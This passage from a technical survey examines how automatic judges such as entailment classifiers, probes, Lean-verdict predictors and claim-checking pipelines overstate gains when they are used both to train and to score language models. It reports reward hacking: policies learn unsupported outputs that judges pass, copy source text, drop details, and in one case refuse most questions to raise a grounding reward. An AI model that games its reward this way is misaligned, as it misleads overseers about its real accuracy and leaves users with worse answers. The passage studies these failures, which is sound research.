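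*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but its pass rate was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's when Mistral Large was the judge. $a-b$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points (12.7 divided by 0.38 is about 33), with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also produced a confident result in the wrong direction, which put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points.

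Separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with a human sample from each model, got the direction right, but its estimate was 14.9 points ahead, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.9, was above the true gap. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate from a judge this poor, including the corrected ones.

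The math questions are in some ways more worrying because nothing looked wrong beforehand. The two models were nearly tied, and the judges' error rates didn't differ clearly between them. Yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with zero well inside the interval. Finding no clear difference in error rates therefore doesn't make it safe to share them. The check also requires human labels from both systems, which removes much of the labeling effort that sharing would save.

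Comparing two systems also takes more labels than estimating one system's rate. If each system's rate has a margin of 3.7 points, as with PPI++ in the invented example, the difference between two independent estimates has a margin of about 5.2. Two hundred labels per system are therefore too few to reliably detect a two-point improvement. To get a margin of two points on the difference when the true rates are near 85%, annotators would have to label about 2,450 outputs from each system without a judge, or about half that with a judge whose $\rho^2$ is 0.5. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number of labels needed, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less.

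Fiedler asks researchers to publish the judge's error rates for each system separately, with confidence intervals, and to state which system's outputs the annotators read. A model before training and the same model after training count as two systems, so a team that wants to report an improvement needs a fresh random sample of the trained model's outputs.

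## How the judge enters training, and why it then overstates the gain

Training a language model on a frozen judge's scores changes the outputs the judge evaluates, which can change the judge's error rates. If a team then scores the trained model with the same judge, some or all of the measured gain may be false.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are supported. The judge passes 90% of the supported outputs and 20% of the unsupported ones.

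| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unsupported | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All outputs | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 69% and the true rate is 70%, so before any training the judge looks excellent.

### Four ways to use the scores

Most methods fit a pattern that Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Search, Verify and Feedback*. A model generates candidate outputs, an automatic verifier scores them, and the scores change what the model produces.

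The simplest method is filtering. If the outputs came from the starting model $\pi_0$ and the threshold is $t$, the new policy $\pi$ learns to imitate the passing outputs by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\mathbf{1}\{s(x,y)\ge t\}\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first factor is 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails, so rejected outputs have no effect. A model that fitted this objective perfectly would write only passing outputs, in the same proportions as before.

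Best-of-n selection draws $n$ outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y)$$

Selecting the highest-scoring of $n$ candidate outputs does not change the model's weights, although a team can then train the model on the selected outputs. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the starting model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates.

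Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. The judge scores two outputs for the same prompt. The higher-scoring one becomes the preferred output $y^+$ and the other becomes $y^-$. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of $y^+$, relative to the starting model, by more than that of $y^-$.

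The judge's mistakes enter DPO as bad pairs. If the team in our example randomly pairs outputs the judge passed with outputs it rejected, about 71% of pairs rank a supported output above an unsupported one, and 2% do the reverse. In the other 27%, both outputs are supported or both are unsupported, so these pairs teach the model what the judge accepts but nothing about support.

Reinforcement learning keeps generating new outputs and scoring them as training proceeds. RLEF uses it to train summarizers on an entailment classifier's score, and FactGRPO uses it to train long answers on automatic claim checking. With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy has a known form:

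$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability of a passing output relative to a rejected one increases by a factor of about 22,000.

The penalty is almost the same for a truthful policy as for one that merely satisfies the judge. In the example, a policy that produced only the supported outputs would diverge from the starting model by $\ln(1/0.70)$, or 0.36. One that produced only the outputs the judge passed, including the 60 unsupported ones, would diverge by 0.37.

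### Thresholded and continuous rewards

The reward can be the judge's raw score or its thresholded verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\beta$ is again 0.1. For two outputs scoring 0.49 and 0.51, using the raw score favours the second by a factor of 1.2, while using the verdict favours it by a factor of 22,000. For outputs scoring 0.85 and 0.95, the verdict favours neither, while the raw score favours the second by a factor of 2.7.

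A continuous reward therefore gives the policy something to learn from even when every output for a prompt passes or every output fails. In those cases, a thresholded reward gives it nothing to learn from under training methods that compare outputs for the same prompt, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

The drawback of a continuous reward is that it keeps increasing with the score after the verdict is settled. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, adding an empty phrase to summaries raised their scores by 0.1 to 0.15. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that increase would multiply the odds of the padded summary over the plain one by 2.7 to 4.5. The average score can also rise without any verdict changing, so a team that reports average scores may report progress when the pass rate hasn't changed.

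A thresholded reward limits this incentive to outputs just below the threshold, but for those outputs the same phrase can raise the reward by a full point. When a judge's scores cluster near 0 and 1, the two rewards are almost the same.

### When a higher reward means more supported outputs

If the judge passes every kind of supported output at the rate $a$ and every kind of unsupported output at the rate $b$, the expected thresholded reward is

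$$pa+(1-p)b = b+(a-b)p$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, the policy can raise this only by raising the true rate $p$. (The same holds for a continuous reward, with the average scores of supported and unsupported outputs in place of $a$ and $b$.)

In this favourable case the judge understates the gain, just as it understates the gap between two systems. If training raises the true rate from 70% to 80%, the pass rate rises by only 7 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the full 10 points.

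Even a poor judge works under this assumption. If it passed 60% of supported outputs and 50% of unsupported ones, the same improvement would raise the expected reward by only one point. The policy would need many more samples to learn from this weak signal, but it would still learn to produce supported outputs more often.

The favourable case makes the strong assumption that $a$ and $b$ are the same for any kind of output the policy might learn to write. A team can measure these rates on a test set, but only as averages over the outputs in that set. The favourable case also treats the judge's errors as random, but a frozen judge gives the same text the same verdict every time.

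### Selection keeps the judge's mistakes

Suppose the team keeps only the 690 outputs that passed. Of these, 630 are supported, so the true rate has risen 21 points, from 70% to 91%. But if the team scores the 690 outputs again with the same judge, all of them pass, and the apparent gain in the pass rate is 31 points.

The 60 unsupported outputs pass again because the frozen judge repeats its errors on the same texts. If its errors were independent between readings, it would pass only about 84% of the 690 outputs on the second reading, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct 91%. The frozen judge passes all 690, so the correction gives $(1-0.20)/0.70$, or 114%. A team that sees an impossible figure like this at least knows something is wrong.

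Drawing more candidates doesn't remove the mistakes. Suppose every prompt has the same mix of outputs as the example and the team picks at random among the candidates that pass. With four candidates per prompt, at least one passes 99% of the time, and the true rate of the chosen outputs is 91%. With a thousand candidates it is still 91%, because the judge passes the other 9% along with the rest.

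If the team trains the model on the 690 outputs, the judge will still reject some of the new texts the model writes, so the pass rate will be below 100%. But the model will also have learned from 60 unsupported examples that weren't marked as different from the others.

Selection has the same effect on real judges. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 judges of each size for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. For two tasks the judges predicted which output people prefer, and for the third they were entailment classifiers that scored factual consistency. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly varied across seeds (standard deviation of at most 1.2 points).

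However, when one judge chose the best of $n$ outputs, it scored its choices higher than the other judges did. Judges that shared its pretraining scored them lower, and judges with different pretraining scored them lower still. Larger judges showed the same gap. The other judges can also be wrong, so the gap reveals only errors peculiar to the judge that chose. An error that all the judges share would still look like a gain.

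### Drift changes the error rates

Training can also teach a model to write unsupported outputs that the judge is more likely to pass. In the table, the true-accept rate stays at 90% while the other two rates change.

| | True rate | False-accept rate | Pass rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 69% | 70% |
| Same accuracy, more false acceptances | 70% | 60% | 81% | 87% |
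| Lower accuracy, even more false acceptances | 60% | 80% | 86% | 94% |

In the last row the model has become worse by 10 points and its pass rate has risen by 17. The correction makes matters worse because it divides the whole increase by 0.7 and attributes it to better outputs. If the false-accept rate has gone from $b$ to $b'$ and the true-accept rate hasn't changed, the correction is too high by

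$$(1-p)\,\frac{b'-b}{a-b}$$

which is 17 points in the second row and 34 in the third. Unlike the 114% that selection produced, 87% and 94% are perfectly plausible figures.

A frozen judge's overall false-accept rate can rise during training even though the judge still passes the same share of each kind of error. Suppose it passes 10% of outputs with invented names and 90% of outputs with slightly wrong numbers. If one unsupported output in eight has a wrong number and the rest have invented names, the overall false-accept rate is 20%. If training raises the share with wrong numbers to five in eight, the rate rises to 60%.

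The reward also does not favor honesty. Changing a rejected, unsupported output so that it passes while remaining unsupported earns a full point, whereas making it supported earns 0.9 on average, because the judge rejects a tenth of supported outputs. Which change the policy makes more often probably depends on which is easier to learn.

In theory, a KL penalty limits the damage. With a thresholded reward and the same mix of outputs for every prompt, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ would keep all passing outputs in their original proportions, so its true rate would approach 91% and never fall. But only the penalty preserves those proportions, because every passing output gets the same reward. When the penalty is weak, a policy can shift towards unsupported outputs that pass, including ones the starting model almost never produced.

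### A test with exactly checked proofs

Tracking drift in a factuality judge takes fresh human labels at every stage of training. Formal mathematics allows a cleaner test because Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepts or rejects each proof without annotators.

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), Milikic, Bamas and colleagues trained a prover, a language model that writes proofs. Waiting for Lean to check the proofs took about 40% of each training step, so they trained classifiers to predict Lean's verdict from the text of a proof, froze them, and used the predictions as rewards. Lean ran at the same time, and its verdict replaced the prediction for any proof it finished checking before the classifier finished the batch.

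One classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, outputs "true" or "false" as a single token. The researchers had set its threshold at 0.86 on separate data. In a single training run, it passed 37.0% of the prover's invalid proofs at step 25 and 74.1% at step 250. These figures cover all the proofs at those two steps, which Lean checked afterwards. Because the first measurement was at step 25, the rise over the whole run may have been larger or smaller.

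The researchers ran the same test with two other judges. The two-stage judge passes a proof only if the single-token classifier passes it at a threshold of 0.5 and a second model, which predicts Lean's error messages, finds no error. The other judge, ModernBERT, is a much smaller classifier. The last column shows the share of 488 test problems that the prover solved on its first attempt after about 170 steps, with Lean checking the answers.

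| Judge used in training | False-accept rate, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Single-token | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The prover solved 53.8% of the problems before this training and 62.4% after training with Lean alone. So the single-token run produced a real gain of about 4 points while its judge was losing the ability to recognize invalid proofs. Lean supplied about 40% of the verdicts in that run, which probably helped. A fourth run used the two-stage judge without verdicts from Lean and reached 59.0%.

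The ModernBERT run resembles the last row of the drift table. The judge's accuracy fell from 58.2% at step 25 to 33.7% at step 250. If it passed nearly all valid proofs at both steps, then the share of valid proofs fell from about 52% to 33% while the pass rate rose from about 94% to almost 100%. ModernBERT was a poor judge from the start, at least at its threshold of 0.5, and a stricter threshold might have delayed the collapse.

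A rising false-accept rate doesn't prove that a prover has learned to fool its judge. As a prover improves, it may stop making crude errors, and its remaining invalid proofs may be harder to recognize. That could explain part of the rise in the first two runs, but not in the ModernBERT run, where the prover got worse. Milikic and colleagues trained only one prover with each of the two weaker judges, but a second run with the two-stage judge gave nearly the same test results as the first. All the runs included a KL penalty, though with a coefficient of only 0.01.

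### Probes as rewards

A probe on a model's hidden states can also supply the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own false claims. Two probes find claims in an answer and estimate whether each is a hallucination. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is that score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

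The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text, so the policy has to change the text to raise its reward. If the probes read the policy's own hidden states, the policy could raise its reward by changing its internal computation without writing anything different. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which had labelled the probes' training data, would have cost about $344,000.

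Only 10 points of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations came from the trained model's ordinary answers. Those answers contained about as many claims as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so the model hadn't simply become less informative. Inserting the corrections while the model was still writing accounts for 35 points, apparently because they made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and the corrections themselves account for the other 13. The 58% also depends on using the same probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

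Gemini also scored the results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so any bias the probes had learned from it could count as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They conclude that the policy learned to correct claims more easily than to evade the probe, but acknowledge that training for longer than their 360 steps could change that.

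A much weaker probe also seems to have helped. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a system that plans a query, selects evidence and writes an answer. Their frozen probe reads the strength of selected attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) and estimates the risk $H$ that the answer is false. The reward is continuous:

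$$R = \alpha R_{\text{task}} - \lambda H$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures word overlap with a reference answer, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights. On pairs of true and false answers that it hadn't seen in training, the probe's AUC was just 0.76. Yet with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 21.2% of the system's answers on one benchmark contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the strongest competing system.

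This is what we would expect from a mediocre judge in the favourable case. The probe was trained on true and false answers, while the evaluation measured faithfulness to the evidence, so the lower rate doesn't just repeat the reward. But the two systems may differ in more than the probe. Removing the probe lowered the average word-overlap score by 2.6 points, which is evidence that the probe improved the answers but doesn't show how much it reduced hallucination.

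### Earlier work on overoptimization

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known attempt to quantify this for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimized a policy against each small judge and tracked how the large model scored the outputs.

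The small judge's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\gamma$.) For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

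They explain the two terms in a way that closely matches selection and drift. If the judge's score is the true score plus independent random noise, choosing high scores also selects for lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, each extra point of judge score brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true score. If the noise has half the variance of the true score, two-thirds of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error makes the gain smaller than it looks, but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality. Larger judges had a smaller $\gamma$, so the decline was slower.

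The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher judge score at a given divergence, but it did not improve the large model's score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization even in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of human ones.

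Gao and colleagues found that a judge trained on more data could withstand more optimization, but had no clean formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting model can't raise the average true score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The judge's training data sets a second limit. A set of $M$ pairwise comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ random draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average. The smaller limit applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

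$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

On this account, a team should let $K$ grow only in line with $\log M$, because faster growth risks overoptimization. More data helps slowly. If the limit is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human annotators. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely and was clearly not proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest judge, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from the starting model and didn't train a policy, so the experiment couldn't capture drift towards outputs that the starting model would almost never write.

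## Summarizers trained and scored by the same entailment classifier

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) is the best-documented case of summarizers being trained on an entailment classifier's scores and then evaluated with the same classifier, though its models are now out of date. People also rated some of the summaries, so readers can check how much of the gain in classifier scores was real.

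The classifier was the original TRUE model, the 11-billion-parameter T5 from Honovich and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.5. It supplied the reward, scored the results, and also labelled the training data for two of the comparison systems.

The main summarizer was another T5 of the same size. It was first trained to imitate the reference summaries in XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles, each with its introductory sentence as the summary. Reinforcement learning started from that supervised model.

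### The reward

For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the reward was

$$r(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log s(x,y) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $s$ is the classifier's probability of entailment, $\pi_0$ is the supervised model and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Roit and colleagues used two settings. The weakly regularized run had $\alpha=0.1$, which makes the exponent 9, so the ideal policy reduces the odds of a summary scoring 0.5 relative to one scoring 1 by a factor of 512. The strongly regularized run had $\alpha=0.2$, which makes the exponent 4 and the factor only 16. It also sampled words at a lower temperature (0.3 instead of 1), so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference between the runs.

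### What the classifier and the raters found

Three raters read each of 100 summaries per system and judged whether the article supported everything in the summary. The table also includes Q², which was not used in training and, like QuestEval, generates questions and compares their answers. The filtered-data system is a supervised model trained only on the reference summaries that the classifier accepted.

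| | Supervised | Filtered data | RL, strong penalty | RL, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Q² | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Human raters | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Length (words) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words also in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

With the weak penalty, the classifier's pass rate rose by 31 points and the human raters' by 29, so the improvement was real and not an artifact of training and scoring with the same classifier. The published margins of error on the human figures are about 5 points either way. They are calculated as if all 300 ratings were independent, but three ratings of the same summary are not. Even if only 100 ratings were counted, a 29-point gain would still exceed the margin of error.

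However, the classifier greatly overestimated how many summaries were faithful. It passed 95% of them, while the raters accepted 57%. Training with the classifier didn't create that gap, because the supervised model already had one of 37 points. There was also a gap on the reference summaries, which no model wrote. The classifier passed 60% of those in the training set, and the raters accepted 24% of a sample from the test set.

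Part of the gap arises because the raters applied a stricter standard than the classifier. Raters had to answer no for any slight deviation, whereas the classifier only had to find entailment more likely than not. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the weakly regularized model's 100 summaries. Roit and colleagues attributed 28 of these to small additions such as a name, a number or a job title, and only ten to contradictions or major inventions. In one case of a small addition, the summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job.

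Most of those small additions had passed the classifier. Roit and colleagues suspect that it accepted some of them because of facts stored in its weights. They acknowledge that training can't remove errors the reward doesn't detect.

The close match between 31 and 29 points was partly luck, because the classifier's error rates changed. If the classifier passed every summary the raters accepted, it must also have passed about 50% of those they rejected to reach its overall pass rate of 64% before training. The same calculation gives 88% after training. If it failed some of the accepted summaries, both figures would be somewhat higher. With a constant false-accept rate of 50%, the pass rate would have risen by only 15 points, half the actual gain.

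A team that had measured the error rates before training and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction afterwards would have estimated the true rate at 89% or more. These calculations are rough because the raters read 100 summaries while the classifier scored the whole test set, but that much sampling error can't explain the rise. As with the Lean provers, the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the summarizer learned to exploit the classifier, because the remaining errors may be subtler.

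In the other two trained systems, the classifier overstated the gain. With the strong penalty, the classifier's pass rate rose by 19 points and the raters' by 12. With the filtered data, the classifier's pass rate rose by 11 points, while the raters' rose by 4, which is well within the margin of error, and Q² rose by only 2.

The reference summaries probably explain why filtering did so little. If the classifier kept 60% of them and the raters would have accepted 24% of the full set, then at most about 40% of the kept summaries would have satisfied the raters. The filtered model was trained to imitate all the kept summaries. Reinforcement learning instead scored the model's own summaries, so it wasn't limited to the references.

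Roit and colleagues also compared their summarizer with an earlier one trained on human preferences. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, which neither system had trained on, theirs scored 3.5 points higher on the classifier used to train it and 0.7 points higher on Q². No people rated those summaries, so the size of the real lead, if there was one, is unknown.

### Shorter summaries and more words from the article

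Training with the weak penalty shortened the summaries by four words on average. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the strongly regularized run whose verdict had changed between two checkpoints, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one. One summary no longer said that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park. It passed, although the boy's age had also changed from three to four.

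Whether a shorter summary is worse depends on the reader. The raters found that the weakly regularized summaries captured the main idea more often than the supervised ones (78% against 62%) and were more often concise (61% against 35%). The lower ROUGE score is weak evidence of harm, since the raters usually considered the reference summaries unfaithful. But the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did collapse, with its summaries shrinking to half the length of the references while its entailment score kept rising.

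Copying was the more obvious danger. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* warned that an entailment measure is easy to game because a document always entails its own first sentence. Summarizers can also learn to copy without an entailment judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rewarded summarizers for writing what people preferred, and the resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Their summaries were accurate 90% of the time on Reddit posts and 95% on news.

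An earlier entailment reward seems to have avoided the problem. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) mainly compared each summary with the reference summary instead of the article, so copying the article earned less reward. The model stayed as abstractive as one trained on ROUGE, but its entailment score rose only from 27.2% to 29.0%.

In Roit and colleagues' study, the share of summary words that also appear in the article rose by 6 points, but the average copied stretch was still only about one word long. They take this as a sign of fewer invented details, which is plausible because deleting a name that isn't in the article also raises the share. But they didn't compare their model with one that copied equally often for some other reason, and such a comparison can change the conclusion.

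Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, had built that control. They sorted training examples into quarters by how many summary words came from the source, trained a separate summarizer on each quarter without optimizing for faithfulness, and had people judge the outputs. On news headlines, the summarizer that copied least took 50% of its words from the source and was faithful 72% of the time, while the one that copied most took 87% and was faithful 89% of the time.

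A new method has to be more faithful than a control that copies just as much from the source. One tested method trained a summarizer only on the words that DAE, the classifier that checks grammatical relations, labeled factual. Human raters found its summaries faithful 86.3% of the time, 3 points above the ordinary model. But interpolating between the controls gives about 87.5% at the same level of copying, so the method does not beat them.

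The same data allow a crude estimate for Roit and colleagues' model. A 6-point rise in copying went with a rise in faithfulness of about 3 points on the headlines and 16 on a set of how-to articles. Even the larger figure leaves 13 of the 29 points unexplained. Neither collection is XSum, though, and the slope there could be different.

### When copying takes over

With longer answers and a newer model, the same kind of reward produced much worse copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with a MiniCheck classifier checking each sentence. The reward was the share of sentences it passed. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the pass rates of copied sentences and of those the model wrote itself, then

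$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences nearly always pass, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$. The model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without improving anything it writes. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one question set. "Copied" is the share of words inside verbatim matches of at least five words, a stricter measure than the single-word overlap in the XSum results.

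| Training | Reward | Copied | Length (words) | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With KL and copying penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Exact match, which measures whether the answer contains the expected short answers, fell in all three runs while the training judge's scores improved. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. Adding a penalty for copying led the model to decline most questions.

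Pham and colleagues then changed which sentences could earn the reward. A sentence counted only if it was mostly the model's own wording, the passages supported it, and the classifier would not have accepted it based on the question alone. The last condition excludes empty statements such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Over four models and five question sets, the original training reward averaged 90.6 for this method, lower than the 92.7 for the run with an ordinary KL penalty.

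Other judges gave different results. When Gemma-4-31B, which took no part in training, was the judge, the new method cut the error rate among self-written sentences by a median of 38%. Human annotators checked one setting and found a smaller drop of about 25%, from 33.2% of sentences unsupported to 24.8%.

### Several metrics instead of one

When nobody rates the outputs, researchers can at least score them with a metric that wasn't used to guide the system. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) did this systematically in *X-FACTOR*. In one experiment, they generated several summaries of each CNN or Daily Mail article with an existing summarizer, used one of four metrics to pick the best, and scored that summary with all four. The gains below are in points over the summarizer's ordinary output.

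| Metric doing the scoring | Gain when it also chose | Average gain when another metric chose |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 14.3 | 5.5 |
| CTC | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| FactCC | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| FactGraph | 10.6 | 2.8 |

For each metric, the measured improvement was roughly three to four times as large when the same metric had also been used to choose the summaries. Some difference is inevitable, because no other summary from the same set can score higher on a metric than the one chosen for its top score on that metric. Chaudhury and colleagues considered the same-metric scores biased and excluded them when comparing methods. They didn't have people rate the chosen summaries, so the smaller gains aren't necessarily accurate either.

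On XSum, the gains carried over less well to other metrics. Choosing by a classifier trained on Adversarial NLI raised that classifier's own score from 75.9 to 86.8, but the FactCC and Q² scores fell slightly.

A newer approach trains on several metrics and reserves others for evaluation. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had each model write two similar summaries of an article and scored both with SummaC and SBERTScore. SBERTScore measures how close each summary sentence is in meaning to the nearest sentence of the article. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs for which the two metrics ranked the summaries differently, and trained the model on the rest with DPO. This avoids having to choose a weight for each metric in a combined reward.

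They evaluated the models with AlignScore and FactCC, neither of which they had used to label the pairs. Both scores rose for all four models on XSum and a collection of Reddit posts. The gains were largest for BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, whose AlignScore on XSum went from 61.9 to 86.6. The same score rose by only 2.6 points for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.7 points for a small DeepSeek model.

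The agreement filter helped in most comparisons but not all. For BART on XSum, with the two most probable summaries as the pair, AlignScore was 79.7 with SummaC alone, 78.5 with both metrics and no filter, and 86.6 with the filter. For GPT-J on the Reddit posts, the filter lowered AlignScore from 95.6 to 93.7.

These results are better evidence than scores from the judge used in training, but the held-out metrics aren't fully independent, since SummaC's final layer was trained on FactCC's data. A copied sentence also gets the highest possible SBERTScore and will usually pass SummaC, so requiring the two metrics to agree can't remove a shared bias toward copying. AlignScore and FactCC also favour copied text, and Ye and colleagues don't report how much their models copied.

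Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of human raters to compare overall quality. It rated the ordinary supervised summaries higher in seven of eight comparisons, though some were close, mainly because they contained more detail. ROUGE-L also fell for most of the models. Ye and colleagues conclude that their models reduce the risk of error by leaving out detail, much as the XSum summarizer had three years earlier.

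## Long-form answers trained on automatic claim checking

Researchers use a claim-checking pipeline to reward answers that a model writes from memory. The pipeline splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence about each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. If the pipeline finds support for $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the simplest reward is the answer's precision, $S/T$.

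A single classifier scores the pair of texts it receives. In a claim-checking pipeline, the policy's answer also determines the number of claims to check and the search queries. The policy can therefore raise its precision without the judge accepting any false claims, for example by making fewer claims or by moving to a subject on which it makes fewer errors.

### VeriScore and earlier pipelines

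Most of the results below rely on VeriScore, a pipeline published in 2024. It extracts only verifiable claims, using the surrounding sentences as context. It then runs a web search for each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. Claims for which the search finds no evidence count as unsupported.

An answer with one correct claim and an answer with fifty both have perfect precision. VeriScore therefore also measures recall and combines the two:

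$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad\qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Here $P$ is the precision and $K$ is the number of claims expected in a full answer, usually the median number across the answers being compared.

Unlike SAFE, an earlier pipeline, VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim is relevant to the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore's designers objected to this check because it also discarded many verifiable claims. Without it, a true but irrelevant statement about gardening counts towards a biography's score.

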